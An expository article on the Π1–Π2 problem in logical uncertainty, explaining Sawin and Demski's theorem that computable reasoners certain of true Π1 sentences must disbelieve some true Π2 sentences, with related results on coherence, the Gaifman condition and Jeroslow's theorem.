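# The Π1–Π2 problem in logical uncertainty

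## Provable facts, universal claims and degrees of belief in arithmetic

The Π1–Π2 problem is a difficulty in logical uncertainty, the study of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that it has neither proved nor refuted. People often assign such probabilities informally. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody has the computing power to calculate this digit, and it is not random, but a sensible person assigns a probability of about 1/10 to each of the ten possible values.

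Π1 and Π2 are two levels of complexity for sentences about the natural numbers. A Π1 sentence is a claim that every number passes some check a computer can finish. A Π2 sentence is a claim that for every number there is some number such that the pair passes a check of this sort. In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if a computable reasoner becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence, and its probabilities fit together in some plausible ways, it must end up assigning very low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences. They did this at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research workshop, according to MIRI's *New report* (2014).

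The difficulty already arises with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Simple arithmetic settles any single case. For example, 100 is 3 + 97, and division shows that 3 and 97 are prime. A computer can check the cases in order, and if the conjecture is false, it will eventually find a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, each of its infinitely many cases has a proof, but it doesn't follow that the conjecture itself has one. A single finite proof would have to cover every case, and perhaps no proof from the usual axioms does. If none does, a reasoner would confirm more and more cases without ever finding a proof, and it seems reasonable for its confidence to approach 1.

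### Four kinds of sentence

These sentences belong to the first-order language of arithmetic. Its variables range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., and it has symbols for addition, multiplication and "the next number", the logical words "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". Logicians call a quantifier bounded if it ranges only over the numbers below some given number, as in "there is a p smaller than n". When all the quantifiers in a formula are bounded, a computer can settle any case of it by checking finitely many possibilities. Here "a finite check" means such a formula, and the letter F will stand for one.

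Sentences with unbounded quantifiers are harder. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts them by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate at the front. The Greek letter shows which quantifier comes first (Σ for "there is", Π for "for every"), and the numeral is the number of alternating blocks. The Π1–Π2 problem involves only the first two levels.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | There is an x with F(x). | A given program halts. |
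| Π1 | For every x, F(x). | Goldbach's conjecture. |
| Σ2 | There is an x such that for every y, F(x, y). | There are only finitely many twin primes. |
| Π2 | For every x there is a y with F(x, y). | There are infinitely many twin primes. |

In the Σ1 example, the check F(x) is whether the program has stopped after x steps. Goldbach's conjecture is Π1 even though it contains the words "there are two primes", because two primes that add up to n are both smaller than n, so the search for them is finite. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To look for a pair above n, one tries n + 1, n + 2 and so on, with no known bound on how far the search must go. According to the encyclopedia entry *Computability Theory*, this search succeeds for every n if and only if the twin prime conjecture is true. Any Π2 sentence can be translated in the same way into the claim that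 a certain program halts on every input.

The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1, and vice versa, because to deny that every number passes a check is to claim that some number fails it. The same reasoning applies to Π2 and Σ2 sentences.

A single example verifies a Σ1 sentence, and a single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but no observation can verify or refute a Π2 sentence. For the twin prime conjecture, finding a new pair settles the claim for only finitely many starting points, and a long search that finds none does not rule out a pair just beyond where it stopped.

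### What Peano arithmetic proves, and what it leaves open

Proofs need axioms, and the standard choice for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). It consists of a few basic laws of succession, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it contains one induction axiom for each property its language can express, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is one of them. We assume throughout that everything PA proves is true.

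PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property logicians call Σ1-completeness. If the number 1,729 passes the check F, for example, then the check is a finite calculation in which each step follows from the basic laws, so the written calculation is a proof of F(1,729). "There is an x with F(x)" then follows by logic. PA also refutes every false Π1 sentence, because the negation of a false Π1 sentence is a true Σ1 sentence. A proof that PA can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture would therefore show that the conjecture is true.

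True Π1 sentences are not always provable in PA. The best-known example is the consistency of PA, written Con(PA). Kurt Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that "n is the code of a proof in PA of 0 = 1" can be settled by a finite check for any given n. Con(PA) is then the Π1 sentence stating that, for every n, n is not the code of such a proof. PA is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(PA).

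The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* outlines the argument. By the diagonal lemma, for any property of code numbers that the language can express, one can construct a sentence D such that PA proves "D is true if and only if the code of D has the property". Applying the lemma to the property of having no proof in PA gives a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G has no proof in PA". If PA proved G, the existence of that proof would be a true Σ1 sentence and hence provable, so by the equivalence PA would also prove the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof in PA, which makes G true. This reasoning can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if Con(PA), then G". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, so PA cannot prove Con(PA) if it is consistent.

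For each number n, PA therefore proves that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove Con(PA), the general statement that no number is such a code. PA might likewise prove every instance of Goldbach's conjecture without proving the conjecture itself.

Since PA does not prove Con(PA), one can add the denial of Con(PA) to its axioms without contradiction. For each particular number, the enlarged theory proves that that number is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but it also has an axiom that some number is such a code. This makes the theory omega-inconsistent, which means that for some formula A it proves the denials of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and also proves "there is an x with A(x)". (Omega is the usual name for the sequence of natural numbers.) No contradiction follows, because a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of the denials, which do not rule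 out a larger x with A(x).

Every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its sentences hold, so the omega-inconsistent theory has one too. Its models contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard numbers, followed by further objects that also obey the axioms of PA. One of these further objects is the code of the supposed proof of 0 = 1. No numeral names that object, so no calculation reaches it. Stronger axioms would not eliminate such structures, because the incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a computer can recognise, and each such extension also has unintended models.

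### Coherent degrees of belief

Probabilities on sentences take the form of a function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call such a function coherent with respect to PA if it meets two conditions:

- If φ is a theorem of PA, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

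The familiar rules of probability follow. A sentence φ and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, so P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ). If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) ≤ 1, which gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). Provably equivalent sentences therefore have the same probability.

Coherence has a second description that is often easier to think with. A complete consistent extension of PA is a consistent set of sentences that contains all the theorems of PA and, for each sentence of the language, either the sentence or its denial. The set of all truths about the standard numbers is one such extension. Many others exist, including some that contain the denial of Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues credit the logician Haim Gaifman with the theorem (1964) that the coherent functions are exactly the probability measures over these extensions,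 where P(φ) is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ. Any such weighting is coherent because every extension contains the theorems and none contains two sentences that exclude each other.

The converse is harder to prove, because measure theory requires the weights to be countably additive, and the two conditions above mention only pairs of sentences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, derive countable additivity from the compactness of first-order logic. If no model makes every sentence in an infinite set true, then some finite subset is already inconsistent, and coherence gives the conjunction of that subset probability 0, so the infinite case follows from the finite one.

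For example, a probability function can put weight 1/2 on the set of all truths about the standard numbers and weight 1/2 on an extension of PA that contains the denial of Con(PA). This function is coherent and gives Con(PA) probability 1/2. Yuan describes the doubt such a function represents as doubt about which model of PA is the true system of natural numbers.

Coherence, however, does not allow doubt about calculations. Suppose a program halts with output 7. The record of its run is a finite calculation, so "this program outputs 7" is a theorem of PA, and every coherent function gives it probability 1, whether or not anyone has run the program. Likewise, a coherent function already gives probability 1 to the correct value of the 10^100th digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore take coherence to describe where a reasoner might arrive after thinking forever, having proved everything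 provable and assigned consistent probabilities to the rest.

A coherent function therefore cannot learn about a universal claim from verified examples. Let G now stand for Goldbach's conjecture, and let e be the sentence that every even number from 4 to a million is the sum of two primes, which a computer can verify. The usual rule for taking in evidence replaces P(G) by the conditional probability P(G and e)/P(e). But P(e) is already 1, so P(G and e) equals P(G) and the probability of G does not change. The same holds for any finite number of further cases. Conditioning on a sentence can change a coherent function only if the sentence has probability below 1, and every theorem has probability 1. Learning that PA is consistent does change the probabilities, as Yuan notes, because it excludes the models in which Con(PA) fails.

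Checking more cases can therefore raise a reasoner's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture only while the reasoner is still working toward a coherent probability function.

### Answers that settle without notice

A computer can only keep approaching a coherent function, because no program can calculate one to any requested accuracy. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and accept either the sentence or its denial, whichever it first finds to leave everything accepted so far with a joint probability above 0. At least one of the two always does. The accepted sentences would form a complete, consistent extension of PA, and a computer could decide which sentences belong to it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, shows that no such extension exists. Mercier and colleagues base their own impossibility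 proof on a construction of this kind.

The next best thing is to approximate. A function P is approximable if there is a program that takes a sentence φ and a stage n, outputs a rational number M_n(φ) between 0 and 1, and for every φ satisfies

M_n(φ) → P(φ) as n grows.

The definition does not specify how fast the approximations must converge. One can compute a computable quantity with an error below one in a thousand and know when that accuracy has been reached. If a quantity is only approximable, the current value may be close to the limit or far from it, and one cannot tell which from the output.

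The yes-or-no version of this idea dates from 1965, when Putnam asked in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* what becomes decidable if a procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. Gold, in *Limiting recursion*, studied problems that an endless sequence of guesses solves in the limit. The program must eventually settle on the right answer, but it need not indicate that it has done so, and usually it cannot.

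Coherent functions of this approximable sort exist. One can be built by going down a list of the sentences of arithmetic, accepting each sentence unless it contradicts PA together with what has already been accepted, and otherwise accepting its negation. A computer cannot decide whether there is a contradiction, but it can provisionally accept the sentence and search for one. If it finds one, it reverses its verdict on that sentence and reconsiders the later ones. The verdict on the first sentence changes at most once, the verdict on the second only a few times, and so on, so every verdict eventually stops changing. The limit is a complete consistent extension of PA, and Mercier and colleagues obtain functions with intermediate degrees of belief by mixing several such extensions.

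They nonetheless judge limit computation to be of little use. They argue that a scientist can trust a statistical method whose guarantees hold only for large samples because theory also indicates how fast the error shrinks, whereas with limit computation "a miss here is as good as a mile". Garrabrant and colleagues similarly object that a program could output arbitrary numbers for a sentence until it finds a proof, and still count as approximating a coherent function. Both objections are fair if one wants a method for reasoning well. But the lax standard makes an impossibility proof stronger, because what no approximable function can achieve is also impossible for any function that meets a stricter standard of computability.

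A program's answers can converge to the truth for every Π1 sentence. For Goldbach's conjecture, the program starts with the answer "true", tests the even numbers in order, and switches permanently to "false" if it finds a counterexample. It changes its answer at most once and ends up right whether or not the conjecture is true. The same procedure works for every Π1 sentence. If "true" counts as belief 1 and "false" as belief 0, the program has Π1 convergence, the property that belief in every true Π1 sentence tends to 1. A program can therefore achieve Π1 convergence when nothing else is required of it.

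The procedure has no counterpart for Π2 sentences. For the twin prime conjecture, a program could output "true" whenever it finds a new pair and "false" while it searches for the next. If there are finitely many pairs, it correctly settles on "false", but if there are infinitely many, it alternates forever. Any other program meant to decide Π2 sentences in the limit also fails on at least one. The diagonal lemma yields a Π2 sentence that is true exactly if the program outputs "false" for it at infinitely many stages, so if the program settles on an answer, that answer is wrong.

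### The Gaifman condition

Nothing in the definition of coherence connects the probability of a universal claim with the probabilities of its instances, except in one direction. "For every x, F(x)" implies "F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)" for each n, so its probability can never be higher than theirs. The Gaifman condition requires that in the limit it also not be lower:

P(for every x, F(x)) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows.

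The requirement applies to every formula with a free variable, whatever quantifiers the formula contains. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) includes an equivalent axiom, stated for "there is" instead of "for every". Gaifman had introduced the requirement in earlier work, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him.

The condition seems almost too obvious to state. The numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on name all the natural numbers, so a universal claim about numbers is true exactly when all its instances are, and it would seem a plain error to give the claim a probability below the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances. Mercier and colleagues compare the claim that all swans are white, which, if the swans form a sequence, just means that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. In the framework of Gaifman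 and Snir, every possible world has the standard numbers as its domain, and worlds differ only in empirical matters such as which coin tosses land heads. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition adds no further requirement under that assumption. The worlds in which some number has a property are the union of the worlds in which 0 has it, those in which 1 has it, and so on, and an ordinary probability measure gives this union the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. The condition would also secure certainty about every true Π1 sentence, though it would make the probabilities far from computable.

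Coherence with PA does not include that assumption about worlds, and the half-and-half function described earlier violates the condition. For each n, the function gives probability 1 to the sentence that none of the numbers 0 to n codes a proof of 0 = 1, because that sentence is a theorem of PA. The limit is therefore 1, but Con(PA) has probability 1/2. The difference of 1/2 is the weight on the extension in which a counterexample exists but is larger than every standard number.

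## How certainty about true Π1 claims leads to disbelief in a true Π2 claim

Abram Demski came to this problem through a probability distribution he proposed in 2012. It draws sentences at random, keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, and defines the probability of a sentence as its chance of ending up in the resulting theory. This distribution violates the Gaifman condition. Unless PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the sentence "there is a counterexample" is consistent with any number of verified cases, so the chance of drawing it never falls below some fixed positive amount. The probability of the conjecture therefore stays below 1 by at least that amount, even if the conjecture is true.

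Demski and other participants spent about a day on his paper at the MIRI workshop in July 2013. Imposing the full Gaifman condition would fix the problem, but the condition is far too strong. A reasoner that is certain of every true Π1 sentence is also certain of every true Σ2 sentence, for a reason explained below. The Gaifman condition then makes it certain of true universal claims whose instances are Σ2, and the same argument repeats at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The reasoner ends up certain of every truth of arithmetic, and no program can approximate such a reasoner.

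Demski therefore hoped that Π1 convergence alone would be enough. This seemed a modest goal, since a program can achieve it by accepting each universal claim until it finds a counterexample. It also seemed promising for self-trust, because the consistency of a set of axioms is a Π1 claim.

During the workshop, Sawin proved that computable probability distributions that meet even this modest demand will disbelieve some true Π2 sentences. He and Demski wrote up the result that month, and MIRI released it in December 2014 as *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*. The proof assumes "plausible coherence properties" that the abstract does not list. According to the abstract, some of the disbelieved Π2 sentences are short.

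### Two assumptions

The following reconstruction of the proof may differ from Sawin and Demski's own in its details. Let f(φ, n) be the reasoner's belief in the sentence φ at stage n. This is the computable quantity M_n(φ) from before, except that nothing yet requires the beliefs to settle. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The derivation assumption: if PA derives ψ from a true Π1 sentence, then f(ψ, n) → 1 as n grows.
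- The negation assumption: f(not φ, n) = 1 − f(φ, n).

The derivation assumption implies Π1 convergence, because every sentence follows from itself. Under this assumption, the reasoner also eventually becomes confident in whatever follows from a true Π1 sentence.

This is much weaker than coherence at every stage, which no program can achieve. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, mentions Demski's weaker requirement from 2012, that stage n give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. A program could treat implications similarly. Once it found a proof that φ implies ψ, it would keep its belief in ψ at least as high as its belief in φ. Then if its belief in φ tends to 1, so does its belief in ψ.

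The derivation assumption also holds for any reasoner whose beliefs converge to a coherent distribution that gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, since coherence requires P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ implies ψ. (Whether such a reasoner can exist is a separate matter, and the proof does not depend on it.)

The negation assumption is stronger than the proof requires. It would be enough for belief in φ to tend to 0 whenever belief in its negation tends to 1, but the exact equation is easier to work with.

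### From true Π1 sentences to true Σ2 sentences

Suppose the Σ2 sentence "there are only finitely many twin primes" is true, and the last pair ends at a number a. Then "there is no pair of twin primes above a", with the actual numeral in place of the letter, is a true Π1 sentence. PA derives the Σ2 sentence from it, so by the derivation assumption, belief in the Σ2 sentence tends to 1.

The same reasoning covers every true Σ2 sentence. If "there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)" is true, then some number a makes the Π1 sentence "for every y, F(a, y)" true, and this logically implies the Σ2 sentence. The reasoner need not know which number a is. It may spend a long time on other candidates, but every false candidate has a counterexample and a has none.

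The denial of a false Π2 sentence is equivalent to a true Σ2 sentence, so belief in the denial tends to 1 and, by the negation assumption, belief in the Π2 sentence tends to 0. The reasoner's beliefs in the four kinds of sentence therefore behave as follows.

| Class | Belief if the sentence is true | Belief if the sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | tends to 1 | tends to 0 |
| Π1 | tends to 1 | tends to 0 |
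| Σ2 | tends to 1 | still open |
| Π2 | still open | tends to 0 |

The two open entries are equivalent, since the negation of a false Σ2 sentence is a true Π2 sentence. If belief in every true Π2 sentence also tended to 1, the reasoner would decide all Π2 sentences in the limit, which no program can do.

Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out probabilities of about a half for at least some of the true Π2 sentences that the reasoner cannot settle. Such probabilities would have been acceptable to someone who uses probabilities to express ignorance about mathematics.

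### A sentence about the reasoner's own belief

The program that computes f is a definite object, and the language of arithmetic can describe its runs. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence G for which PA proves the following equivalence:

G is true if and only if, for every m, there is a stage n > m with f(G, n) < 1/(m + 1).

The number m sets both how late the stage must be and how low the belief must be. For example, suppose we want a stage after the millionth at which belief in G is below 1/100. If G is true, taking m to be a million gives a later stage at which the belief is below one in a million, and so below 1/100. So G is true if and only if belief in G falls below every positive bound at arbitrarily late stages.

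The right-hand side of the equivalence is a Π2 sentence. It is true exactly when, for every m, some number y codes both a stage n later than m and a complete record of the program's run on G and n that ends in an output below 1/(m + 1). Given m and y, a computer can check in finitely many steps whether y is such a code. G is provably equivalent to this sentence, so it counts as Π2 here.

Now suppose that G is false. Then for some m, belief in G is at least 1/(m + 1) at every stage after m. For instance, if m is 9, belief in G is at least 1/10 from stage 10 on. The claim that this bound holds is a true Π1 sentence, because it requires only that every stage after m pass a finite check. PA derives the denial of G from this sentence, using the equivalence above. By the derivation assumption, belief in the denial of G tends to 1, so by the negation assumption, belief in G tends to 0. But then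 belief in G must fall below 1/(m + 1) at some stage after m, which is a contradiction.

So G is true, and therefore the reasoner's belief in G falls below every positive bound at arbitrarily late stages. If that belief converges, it converges to 0.

G resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", but it is not paradoxical. The liar sentence is true if it is false and false if it is true, whereas G is true. Yet the reasoner's belief in G gets arbitrarily close to 0, and its belief in G's negation, which is false, gets correspondingly close to 1.

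This also makes sense of the abstract's mention of short sentences. G has to contain a description of the program, so its length depends mainly on the program's length. It does not depend on how low the belief sinks, because the same sentence covers every bound.

### Self-reference one level down

Self-reference alone does not produce this kind of failure. Let H be a Π1 sentence provably equivalent to "belief in H is at most 1/2 at every stage". If H were true, belief in it would tend to 1 and so exceed 1/2 at some stage, making H false. So H is false, and belief in it exceeds 1/2 at some stage.

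The reasoner is wrong about H at that stage, but the mistake doesn't last. The calculation in which belief in H exceeds 1/2 is finite, so PA can verify it and refute H, and belief in H then tends to 0. One bad stage is therefore enough to settle H, but not G, which requires infinitely many bad stages.

### Slightly weaker confidence gives slightly weaker disbelief

The problem remains without a demand for complete certainty. Suppose that belief in the consequences of a true Π1 sentence only has to end up above 0.99 and stay there. Let G′ be a sentence equivalent to "belief in G′ is below 0.01 at arbitrarily late stages". If G′ were false, its denial would follow from a true Π1 sentence, so belief in the denial would end up above 0.99 and belief in G′ would stay below 0.01. That would make G′ true, a contradiction. G′ is therefore true, and belief in it is below 0.01 at arbitrarily late stages.

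So G′ is true, and the reasoner's belief in it drops below 0.01 again and again. The same argument works for any threshold between 1/2 and 1. With a threshold of 0.9, some true Π2 sentence gets a belief below 0.1 at arbitrarily late stages. A reasoner can make its errors about Π2 sentences milder by being less confident about Π1 sentences, but a small reduction in confidence makes the errors only slightly milder.

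### Why the reasoner cannot simply learn that G is true

The reasoner can't follow this proof that G is true because the proof depends on the two assumptions about the program, and PA cannot prove that the program satisfies them both. If it could, PA could carry out the whole argument and prove G. Belief in G would then tend to 1, since a theorem of PA follows from any true Π1 sentence, such as "every number equals itself". But belief in G comes arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late stages, so PA does not prove G. It does not refute G either, because G is true and PA proves only truths.

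The same argument shows that adding a true Π1 sentence to PA is never enough to prove G. G is therefore harder to prove than Con(PA), which is itself a true Π1 sentence. The reasoner becomes certain of Con(PA), and of the consistency of every other consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, but it cannot derive G from these facts.

Correcting the program by hand does not remove the problem. A programmer who knows that G is true could fix the belief in G at 1 and the belief in its denial at 0, and leave everything else unchanged. The new program still satisfies both assumptions, because no true Π1 sentence implies the denial of a true sentence. But the diagonal lemma supplies a different true sentence for the new program, and the program's beliefs in that sentence again come arbitrarily close to 0.

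The theorem implies that the program still has a failure of this kind after any finite number of such corrections. The original program therefore had infinitely many such failures, since otherwise the programmer could have corrected them all.

### The theorem as a clash of demands

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presents Sawin and Demski's theorem as a conflict between four desirable properties, which no reasoner can have together. The reasoner's limiting beliefs should have a computable approximation. They should be non-dogmatic, meaning that only provable sentences get probability 1 and only refutable ones get probability 0. They should be "Gaifman inductive", so that belief in a Π1 sentence approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances. And they should be coherent in some very weak sense.

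This is correct, but if non-dogmatism has its strict meaning, the conflict has a much simpler proof than the theorem's. PA proves every instance of Con(PA) without proving Con(PA) itself. Gaifman inductivity therefore requires the probability of Con(PA) to be 1, and non-dogmatism requires it to be less than 1. No reasoner can meet both requirements, even one that no program can approximate, and the proof doesn't need a sentence like G.

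The theorem matters more for a milder form of non-dogmatism, which requires only that no true sentence get probability 0. Certainty about Con(PA) is compatible with this requirement. A reasoner certain of every truth of arithmetic would also meet it, though no program could approximate such a reasoner. The proof about G shows that a program whose beliefs settle cannot meet it while also satisfying the derivation and negation assumptions. This seems to me the more worrying result, because probability 0 for a true sentence is an error, whereas probability 1 for an unprovable truth is at least certainty about something true.

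In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution on logical sentences that learns universal claims from their instances. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Sawin and Demski with showing that the workshop result implies this distribution has no computable approximation.

### An agent that waits for twin primes

G is an artificial sentence, and its self-reference can make the failure look like a trick. A toy agent with no self-reference shows the same pattern of belief. It considers only the sentence "there are infinitely many twin primes", which is Π2, and goes through the numbers in order. Its belief in the sentence is

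1/(1 + k),

where k is the number of numbers it has checked since it last completed a pair. Its belief in the denial is 1 minus this.

When the agent reaches 73, it completes the pair (71, 73), so k is 0 and its belief is 1. Its belief then falls to 1/2 at 74, 1/3 at 75, and eventually 1/30 at 102, because it finds no new pair in that range. At 103 the agent completes the pair (101, 103), and its belief returns to 1.

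Later waits are sometimes longer. The table lists the successive record lows from this point up to 810.

| Last pair completed | Number reached just before the next pair is complete | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| (71, 73) | 102 | 1/30 |
| (311, 313) | 348 | 1/36 |
| (347, 349) | 420 | 1/72 |
| (659, 661) | 810 | 1/150 |

The belief has no lowest value. For any N, let N! be the product of the numbers from 1 to N. Then the numbers from N! + 2 to N! + N are all composite, because N! + 2 is divisible by 2, N! + 3 is divisible by 3, and so on. The agent cannot complete a pair in this stretch, so by the end the belief is at most 1/N.

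If there are only finitely many twin primes, the agent eventually completes the last pair, k then grows forever, and the belief tends to 0. This is correct, and the derivation and negation assumptions require it. If there are infinitely many, the belief returns to 1 infinitely often, but it also falls below every positive bound at arbitrarily late stages, so the agent would repeatedly come close to rejecting a true sentence.

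### Why patience is not enough

The agent is too impatient. Pairs of twin primes become rarer among larger numbers, so a wait of 150 numbers is weaker evidence that the pairs have stopped near a trillion than near 800. A more patient agent could set its belief to 1/(1 + k/√x), where x is the number it has reached. At 102 its belief is about 0.26, compared with 1/30 for the first agent. If the pairs stop, k grows roughly like x, which is faster than √x, so the belief still tends to 0. If the pairs continue and the gaps between them grow more slowly than √x, as number theorists expect but have not proved, the dips in belief eventually become shallower and the belief tends to 1.

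So the patient agent probably gets the twin prime conjecture right in the limit, whether it is true or false. The difficulty is finding one rule that works for all Π2 sentences.

A reasoner can safely start by believing a Π1 sentence, because a single counterexample will correct it if the sentence is false. A Π2 sentence is false if any one of a series of Π1 sentences is true. For the twin prime conjecture, these are "there is no pair above 73", "there is no pair above 103", and so on. The pair (101, 103) refutes the claim about 73 but not the claim about 103. If one of these Π1 sentences is true, the reasoner has to come to believe it, but it will never receive a signal to do so. It therefore has to begin doubting the Π2 sentence after some finite wait, and every computable rule for how long to wait is too short for some true Π2 sentence.

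The wait for the next pair of twin primes does not depend on the reasoner, so a sufficiently patient rule may be good enough. But the next example in G's favour is a stage at which the reasoner's own belief in G has fallen to a new low, so it cannot appear until the reasoner has almost stopped believing G. A more patient reasoner only has to wait longer for it.

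## Why no coherent belief that settles can be certain of every true Π1 claim

The proof about G does not require the reasoner's beliefs to settle. If they do settle to a coherent distribution, the failure already occurs among the Π1 sentences. A coherent, approximable distribution cannot have Π1 convergence, and for every ε > 0 it gives some true Π1 sentence a probability below ε. This follows from the definitions and the diagonal lemma, by a different argument from Sawin and Demski's.

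Let f(φ, n) again be the program's guess for φ at stage n. Suppose that the guesses for each φ converge to P(φ), and that P is coherent. The guesses need not be coherent at any finite stage.

### A sentence about the first settled stage

Stage N is settled for φ if every later guess for φ is within 1/8 of the guess at N. Suppose the guesses for φ are 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.52, and then decrease towards 0.5. Stage 1 is not settled because 0.3 is too far from 0.9, and stage 2 is not settled because 0.6 is too far from 0.3. Stage 3 is settled because every later guess lies between 0.5 and 0.6.

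Since the guesses for each sentence converge, they are eventually all within 1/16 of the limit and so within 1/8 of each other, which means every sentence has a settled stage. Someone watching the program can't tell that a stage is settled, because a large jump may still come. The claim that N is settled for φ is Π1, since it requires every later stage to pass a finite check. Its denial is Σ1, so PA proves the denial whenever it is true.

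By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence R for which PA proves the following equivalence:

R is true if and only if some stage is settled for R and the guess for R at the first such stage is below 1/2.

Let N* be the first stage that is settled for R, and let S be the sentence "N* is settled for R", with N* written as a numeral. S is a true Π1 sentence. PA proves that each earlier stage is unsettled, because one later guess far from the guess at that stage is enough to show this. PA also proves what the guess at N* is, because the program computes it in finitely many steps. So PA together with S proves that N* is the first settled stage, and it decides R from the guess there.

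Coherence then limits the probability of S, since a sentence is never more probable than what it implies.

| Guess for R at N* | What PA proves | Limit of the guesses | Bound on P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | S implies R | P(R) is below 5/8 | P(S) ≤ P(R) < 5/8 |
| 1/2 or more | S implies not R | P(R) is at least 3/8 | P(S) ≤ 1 − P(R) ≤ 5/8 |

In both cases P(S) is at most 5/8, although S is true. With the example's guesses for R, N* would be 3 and the guess at N* would be 0.6. R would be false, P(R) would be 0.5, and P(S) would be at most 0.5.

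Convergence guarantees that N* exists, and coherence gives the inequalities in the last column. The argument does not assume that the reasoner is confident of any Π1 sentence. The word "first" in R plays the same role as "earlier" in the key sentence of Rosser's version of the incompleteness theorem. That sentence states roughly that for every proof of it there is an earlier proof of its negation.

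The tolerance of 1/8 is arbitrary. With a tolerance of 1/100, the same argument gives a true Π1 sentence whose probability is at most 0.51. A single round of the argument never brings the bound below 1/2, but further rounds do.

### Repeating the argument

If P(S) is 0, a true Π1 sentence already has the lowest possible probability. Otherwise we can condition on S, which means replacing P by the distribution

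P′(φ) = P(φ and S) / P(S).

P′ is coherent, because theorems still get probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences still add up. It is also approximable. A program can divide its estimate of P(φ and S) by its estimate of P(S), and the quotients converge because P(S) is above 0. Mercier and colleagues make the same observation about conditional probabilities in general. The program for P′ contains S, but this step only requires that the program exist, so nobody has to find N*.

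The argument therefore applies to P′ as well, and gives a second true Π1 sentence S′ with P′(S′) ≤ 5/8. Multiplying by P(S), we get

P(S and S′) ≤ (5/8)² ≈ 0.39.

The conjunction of two Π1 sentences is equivalent to a single Π1 sentence, so this again bounds the probability of one true Π1 sentence. After k rounds the bound is (5/8)^k, which is about 9.5% for k = 5, 0.9% for k = 10, and less than one in a million for k = 30. If some conjunction reaches probability 0 along the way, the process stops there, with a true Π1 sentence assigned probability 0.

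A coherent distribution P spreads weight over the complete consistent extensions of PA. The extensions that contain every true Π1 sentence contain the first k of these sentences, so their total weight is at most (5/8)^k for every k, and is therefore 0. An extension drawn at random from P thus contains, with probability 1, a false Σ1 sentence, such as the claim that some program halts when in fact it runs forever.

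The set of all truths about the standard numbers is one of the extensions that together have weight 0. So the earlier half-and-half function, which gives that set weight 1/2, is coherent but not approximable.

### The yes-or-no case

In August 2013, Demski wrote in Laurent's mailing-list thread *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (2013) that he and others had been unsure whether Sawin's result was new. Logicians had published a closely related theorem decades earlier: if a consistent theory contains PA, and a program can decide in the limit which sentences are its theorems, then the theory does not contain every true Π1 sentence. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) attributes this theorem to Jeroslow's *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975).

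A complete consistent extension of PA amounts to a coherent distribution whose only values are 0 and 1. Jeroslow's theorem already rules out Π1 convergence for these distributions. The argument with R and S extends this result to distributions that take intermediate probabilities and adds the numerical bound.

One can also reach Jeroslow's theorem from Gödel and Rosser's. A program with access to a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given ordinary program halts, can decide exactly the questions that an ordinary program can decide in the limit. The proof of Rosser's theorem about complete extensions relies on PA's ability to verify what an ordinary program does. PA can't always verify a run that uses the oracle. It can confirm the oracle's answer when a program halts, but the answer that a program never halts is a true Π1 sentence, which PA may be unable to prove.

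A theory that contains all the true Π1 sentences can verify these runs, so Rosser's argument also applies to such theories. It shows that no program with a halting oracle can decide membership in a complete consistent extension of PA that contains every true Π1 sentence. The conclusion is false if the extension may omit some true Π1 sentences, since the list construction gives complete extensions of PA that a program can decide in the limit. Salehi and Seraji point out that two published attempts to extend the Gödel–Rosser theorem to theories that no program can list were wrong. One implied that a weak theory of arithmetic together with all true Π1 sentences would leave some Σ1 sentence undecided, but that theory proves every true Σ1 sentence and contains the Π1 negation of every false one.

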